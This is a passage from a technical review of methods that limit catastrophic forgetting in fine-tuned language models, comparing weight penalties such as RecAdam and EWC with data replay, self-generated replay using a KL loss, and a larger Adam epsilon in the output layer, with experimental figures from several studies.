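The penalty itself is less likely to lead to a better solution. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that ordinary gradient descent already tends toward the solution closest to its starting point in Euclidean distance. A uniform penalty favours the same solution. In the two-weight example, plain training and RecAdam both stop at w = 4 and v = 2, the closest point to the start that fits the new data. Adam doesn't follow the gradient exactly, so the two solutions match less closely in practice.

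EWC can do better here because it lets weights that are unimportant to the old task move freely. In the two-weight example, v is such a weight, so EWC reaches the harmless solution. The same freedom makes EWC fail on the biographies. The law weight also seems unimportant while "law" is an unlikely answer, but once that weight has grown, it determines the model's output. EWC measures importance at the original parameters, where it cannot distinguish a weight that will never matter to the old task from one that will matter after it moves.

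For some models, no set of weights works well on both the old and new data. Marek and colleagues trained models of the same size on different amounts of English, then on Spanish with a penalty on changes in their English output. When the penalty was strong, the models that had seen the most English still hadn't reached the target loss on Spanish after 100 passes through the data. Larger models with the same English loss forgot less, because they had more spare capacity.

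## Replay and output-layer changes as alternatives to a weight penalty

RecAdam needs only the original weights from the first stage. Developers who still have some of the old data can use replay instead. Those who don't can have the model generate substitute data, or change how the optimiser treats the output layer.

### Old and new tasks in a speech model

In *FAMA*, Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder-decoder model that converts speech to text. In the first stage, it learned to transcribe English and Italian from about 150,000 hours of recordings. In the second, it also learned to translate between the two languages. The recordings stayed almost the same, so the main change was in the required output. For each recording, the training target was the transcript with probability p and the translation otherwise.

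The team tried two values of p and two learning rates on their smaller model, which has 475 million weights. At a learning rate of 0.001, the word error rate (the number of wrong words per 100 words of the correct transcript) rose by 3 to 4 points almost at once for both values of p, and it had not recovered when the team stopped these runs at 100,000 steps. At 0.0001 and p = 0.5, the model's perplexity on transcripts slowly returned to near its original level. With p = 0.2 it stayed higher, which raised the word error rate by about 0.8 points. The extra translation training improved COMET, a score for translation quality, by only 0.005.

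Papi and colleagues conclude that they avoided catastrophic forgetting only by sampling the two tasks equally. But they compared just two ratios, and equal sampling did not help at the higher learning rate. Equal sampling also protected the larger model, with 878 million weights, less completely than the small one. During the second stage, the small model's average error rate stayed at 8.9 in English and fell from 12.4 to 12.3 in Italian. The larger model's rose from 7.9 to 8.0 in English and from 11.7 to 12.3 in Italian, though the whole Italian increase came from one of the three test sets.

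### The original objective as an extra loss

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroPrompt*, did something similar with text. They pre-trained a Chinese T5 and then trained it on many labelled tasks at once, so that it could attempt new tasks without examples. To limit forgetting, they kept a masked-word loss beside the loss on the labelled tasks:

L = λ · L_sup + L_MLM

L_sup is the loss on the labelled tasks, L_MLM is the masked-word loss, and λ is a fixed weight, unlike RecAdam's λ(t). Adding L_MLM raised the average score on 56 unseen tasks from 46.16 to 47.43. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.5 without L_MLM and 0.8 with it.

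Nearly half of this gain comes from three keyword-extraction tasks, and the average gain on the other 53 is about 0.7 points. The team attributes the improvement to less forgetting, but none of the 56 tasks tests T5's original ability to fill gaps in text. The labelled training sets were also small, with 128 examples per class for classification, so the extra loss may have helped by reducing overfitting.

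### How much old text is enough

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting in 1,500 runs. They pre-trained five decoder-only models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text, then continued next-token training on one of 12 fields. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of web text in the training mixture from 0 to 5%. They measured each model at the point where its loss on held-out text from the new field was lowest.

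This formula predicted the loss on old text with an average error of about 0.5%:

loss after = loss before + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

N is the number of weights, D the number of new tokens and p the share of old text. The team fitted the five constants separately for each field. Forgetting increases with D because the model can train longer on a larger dataset before it overfits, so its weights drift further. It decreases with N because a larger model has more room for both kinds of text. B measures how much replay helps. With 1% old text, a model forgets as little as one with 1 + 0.01·B times as many weights and no replay.

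The fitted constants show how much of the middle term a 1% share removes:

| New text | B | α | Removed by 1% old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 9,135 | 0.74 | 96% |
| Program code from GitHub | 1,512 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 544 | 0.74 | 75% |
| English Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 51% |

Bethune and colleagues say that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting. By their formula, it still leaves about half of the middle term for Wikipedia, though Wikipedia resembles the original web text and caused little forgetting anyway. Replay also leaves E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every field. The team attributes E to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pre-training and would raise the loss somewhat even if the model trained only on old text.

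The 1% share had almost no effect on how well the models learned the new text. It also needed very little data, only about 600,000 old tokens in one run of 1,800 steps. But the old text must be varied enough. When the team repeatedly trained a small model on a few old passages, the model overfitted to them and its loss on other old text rose.

These runs used at most 30 million new tokens, and the learning rate was a thirtieth of its peak in pre-training. Second pre-training stages are often much longer, which may be one reason developers usually replay more than 1%.

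### Letting old and new text compete

A fixed share spends the same effort on old text at every step, even before the model has forgotten anything. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the share change during training. At each step, their method draws twice as many passages as it needs, half of them old and half new, and gives each one a score:

- **New passage:** the current model's loss minus the loss of a specialist model trained only on the new text. A high score means there is still much to learn.
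- **Old passage:** the current model's loss minus the original model's loss. A high score means the model has forgotten something.

The model then trains on the half with the highest scores. Suppose the model's loss on a new passage is 2.0 and the specialist's is 1.8, while the model's loss on an old passage has risen from 1.5 to 1.6. The new passage scores 0.2 and the old one 0.1, so the new one ranks higher. Once the model's loss on the new passage has fallen to 1.85, that passage scores only 0.05 and ranks below the old one.

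At the start of training, every old passage scored zero, so the method replayed none. By the end, old text made up 19% to 32% of each batch. The method also favoured the kinds of old text that the model was forgetting most, sampling some at up to 2.1 times their normal frequency.

On legal text, Nemotron-12B learned as much as with a fixed 10% share, but its loss on old text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125. Its benchmark scores fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The results for Qwen3.5-9B on German text are more mixed:

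| | Loss on German | Rise in loss on old text | Drop on benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 |
| 32% old text throughout | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Replay on Demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

Qwen's training data is not public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's instead. With that data, replaying a fixed share protected the benchmark scores better, mostly on reasoning and mathematics. They ran each setting only once and advise against giving small differences much weight.

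The method needs a specialist model and an extra pass through all the candidate passages at every step. A smaller model can select the passages in advance. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model selected text for a 35-billion-parameter one, the text worked about as well as a fixed share of 32%.

### What replay has in common with EWC

In an appendix, Thede and colleagues show how replay relates to weight penalties. If the replayed text comes from the original corpus and the weights have moved only a little, the average rise in the old loss is about

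½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*)

where F is the full Fisher information, which RecAdam's penalty replaces with a single number for all weights. Replay needs no such simplification, because it uses the old loss itself. It also remains accurate when the weights move far from θ*.

When replay uses substitute text, the original model is probably not at a minimum of the replay loss, so the loss has a nonzero gradient at the original weights. Training can then lower the replay loss by learning the substitute text, without preserving the model's old abilities. Thede and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the weaker benchmark results with Qwen.

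They also calculate how much weight the old data would get if every token counted equally, as in a strict Bayesian treatment. For Nemotron, the old loss would count about 4,000 times as much as the new loss, whereas a 32% replay share makes it count about half as much. Replay therefore also favours the new task far more than the Bayesian argument would, but unlike RecAdam's penalty, a fixed replay share stays in force until training ends.

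### Replay text that the model writes itself

Developers who have none of the old data may be able to generate a replacement. If a decoder-only model has learned its next-token probabilities well, sampling from it one token at a time produces text much like its training corpus.

Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before the second stage and prompt it with only a start-of-document marker, whereas STOC prompts with snippets from the new data. They sample each token from the copy's probabilities until the text reaches a fixed length. The method worked even on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which its developers had trained further to answer users. The model wrote the openings of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

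They tried two losses on the generated text. One is the usual next-token loss. The other is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the old and new probabilities for every possible next token w:

KL = Σ_w p_old(w) · log(p_old(w) / p_new(w))

On self-generated text, the next-token loss and the KL divergence have the same gradient on average, but the KL divergence is less noisy. If the original model gave "doctor" a probability of 0.7 and "nurse" 0.3, a single sampled sentence contains only one of the two words, and the next-token loss pushes the model toward that word alone, while the KL divergence pushes it toward the original probabilities of both.

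In the four digit tasks where ordinary training had wiped out the earlier skills, self-generated replay prevented the loss completely. The team then trained a model with 205 million weights on general web text, followed by 10 million tokens of mathematics. The model forgot least when replay used the KL divergence, whether the replay text was real or generated, and slightly more when it used the next-token loss. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary training, so limiting the changes to a model's weights doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

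For Llama, the new task was writing Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Replay with the KL divergence almost eliminated the drop on three knowledge benchmarks, whether the replayed text was generated or came from the training corpus of another model, OLMo 3. With the next-token loss on the OLMo text, Llama forgot more than it did without replay. This is the slope-term problem again, because the next-token loss trains the model to fit an unfamiliar corpus. The KL divergence avoids this problem because it is zero at the original weights, whatever text the developer uses.

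### When generated replay is not enough

Even good replay data can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, which is at most about 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million weights. When they trained such a model on 20 tokens per weight, it could then learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but the model trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could not do both. Some small models in practical use are trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight.

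Where there is enough room, replay also reduces the need for a low learning rate and the longer training that comes with it. With replay, the team's models quickly reached the target loss on Spanish at a high learning rate and kept most of their English.

Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million weights, and only Llama has more than a billion. Wang and colleagues found that replaying generated text was much less effective than replaying real text when the data were invented biographies. The two results may differ because generated text doesn't need to be as accurate when the data are general text. An inaccurate generated document can still preserve grammar and common knowledge, but it is unlikely to repeat the birthday of one particular person out of 100,000.

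### Why absent words drift

The output layer of a language model has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies that row by h, its internal representation of the text so far. The gradient of the loss for the row is

(p − 1) · h for the correct token, and p · h for every other token

where p is the probability that the model gave the token. Training therefore raises the score of the correct token and lowers the rest. Over time, a common word gets pushed both ways. A word that never occurs in the new text only gets pushed down.

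These downward pushes are tiny because p is tiny, but they nearly always point the same way. Adam divides them by their own typical size, √v̂, so the row of an absent word moves almost as fast as any other weight. When a model trains on Korean, for example, the scores of many English words fall for thousands of steps, and its loss on English text rises.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, tested how much this matters by freezing one part of the network at a time. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five stable settings, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing weights with equally small gradients in the input layer or the rest of the network removed less than 3%. The input layer hardly has this problem because a word's input row gets a gradient only when the word occurs.

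### A larger ε in one layer

Their remedy changes one number, the ε that Adam adds to √v̂ before dividing by it, which is normally 10⁻⁸. Han and colleagues raised it to 10⁻⁴ in the output layer and left it alone elsewhere. If a weight's gradient always has the same size s, its step is s/(s + ε) of the full learning rate:

| Row in the output layer | s | Step with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step with ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
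| Absent word | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 83% | 0.05% |
| Common word | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 33% |

The values of s are illustrative but within the range the team measured. Rows for words absent from the new text almost stop changing, while rows for common words keep changing, but more slowly. The method requires no old data, word list or extra memory. Freezing the rows of tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new text worked about equally well in most settings.

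The team trained eight decoder-only models with 160 million to 12 billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean, then measured how much their loss rose on English text and code.

| Model | Rise in old loss, ordinary ε | Larger ε | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, reduced learning rate | 1.448 | 0.388 | 73.2% | +9.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% | +10.9% |
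| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% | +5.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% | +0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% | +2.2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% | +1.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% | +0.8% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% | +1.1% |

Han and colleagues give a range of 39.4% to 67.9% for seven stable configurations. This range excludes Pythia-160M, whose training collapsed at the learning rate they would normally have chosen. The old loss rose by 3.1 with the ordinary ε and by 3.8 with the larger one.

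Pythia-410M's results are less stable than the table shows. The table averages three runs. Over six runs, the method removed only 32.7% of the forgetting and learning fell by 7.0%, because two runs kept little of the model's old ability and learned less Korean. If the table used the six-run average, the range for the seven models would start at about 33%. The method was also less effective at high learning rates. At a rate of 0.001, it removed less than 10% of the forgetting in six of the eight models.

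The best remedy depends on what the new text leaves out. When the team fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, the larger ε removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Most of the damage here was in the rest of the network, where the same weights hold old and new abilities. Developers can estimate the risk before training by measuring what share of the old kind of text consists of tokens that are rare in the new corpus. For Pythia, this share was 34% when the new corpus was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean, and forgetting increased in the same order. The share can be used to rank corpora for one model, but not to predict how much a model will forget.

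The change also has to be made during training. Editing the drifted rows afterwards reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, apparently because other changes in the same rows had partly compensated for the drift, and removing it left them with nothing to offset.

### The targeted change against a uniform pull

RecAdam's uniform pull also holds back the weights that the new task needs. It gives no extra protection to the output-layer rows for words absent from the new data. Those rows probably drift further than most, because Adam pushes hardest against the penalty when a gradient keeps its direction. Han and colleagues found that weights with small gradients, which include most of the output layer, moved mainly in one direction, while those with the largest gradients went back and forth. Nothing slows the drift once RecAdam's penalty has faded.

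Han and colleagues did not test RecAdam, but they did test a uniform quadratic penalty of constant strength. These are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean:

| | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Larger ε in the output layer | 69.5% | +0.4% |
| Uniform penalty, strength 10 | 11.2% | −1.3% |
| Uniform penalty, strength 30 | 29.3% | −4.4% |
| Uniform penalty, strength 100 | 64.3% | −15.4% |
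| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 98.8% | −53.8% |
| LoRA | 12.0% | −27.1% |
| KL penalty without old data | 96.5% | −95.3% |

The uniform penalty can preserve nearly as much as the larger ε, but it reduces learning much more. The gap was smaller on OLMo-2-1B, where a penalty of strength 10 removed 42.0% of the forgetting and 3.1% of the learning, while the larger ε removed 58.3% of the forgetting with no loss of learning. Both runs also included 1% old text. A penalty that stays on does reduce forgetting, so the uniform penalty alone can't explain why RecAdam failed to protect T5 in the main news experiment. RecAdam's penalty faded within the first 5% of that run.

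The effect of the KL penalty depends heavily on the text it is applied to. Marek and colleagues applied it to old or substitute text, so it held the model to its old outputs there but left it free to change on the new task. Without such text, the penalty holds the model to its old outputs on Korean, which the second stage is meant to change.

Han and colleagues left out EWC because it needs the original data to estimate importance. Šliogeris and colleagues had already used public exam questions instead, so EWC would have been a feasible and stronger competitor.

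Combining the larger ε with replay removed more forgetting than either did alone. On Qwen, replaying 1% old text removed 27.7% of the forgetting, the larger ε removed 69.5%, and both together removed 79.8%. On OLMo, the figures were 38.4%, 42.9% and 74.4%. Replay alone removed much less forgetting than Bethune and colleagues' summary would suggest, so their 1% rule doesn't carry over to a new language.

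### What remains untested for BART and T5

None of these six works compares its method with RecAdam, and only Han and colleagues include a quadratic penalty toward the original weights. Only *ZeroPrompt* tested an encoder-decoder text model. FAMA also has an encoder and a decoder, but its input is speech. The other four used models that predict the next token.

Replay should carry over to BART and T5 most easily, because a developer can mix the original gap-filling task into any second stage. Self-generated replay is harder to transfer because BART and T5 were trained to repair existing text, so they can't be expected to write a representative corpus from a start marker. A developer could instead take any general text, corrupt it as in pre-training, and use a KL penalty to keep the model's repairs close to those of the original model. Marek and colleagues' success with substitute text makes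 this plausible.

BART and T5 share the cause of the output-layer drift, since their decoders also choose each token from a full vocabulary. The benefit of changing the output layer would probably depend on the corpus, because a second stage in a new language leaves far more of the old vocabulary unused than one on English emails.
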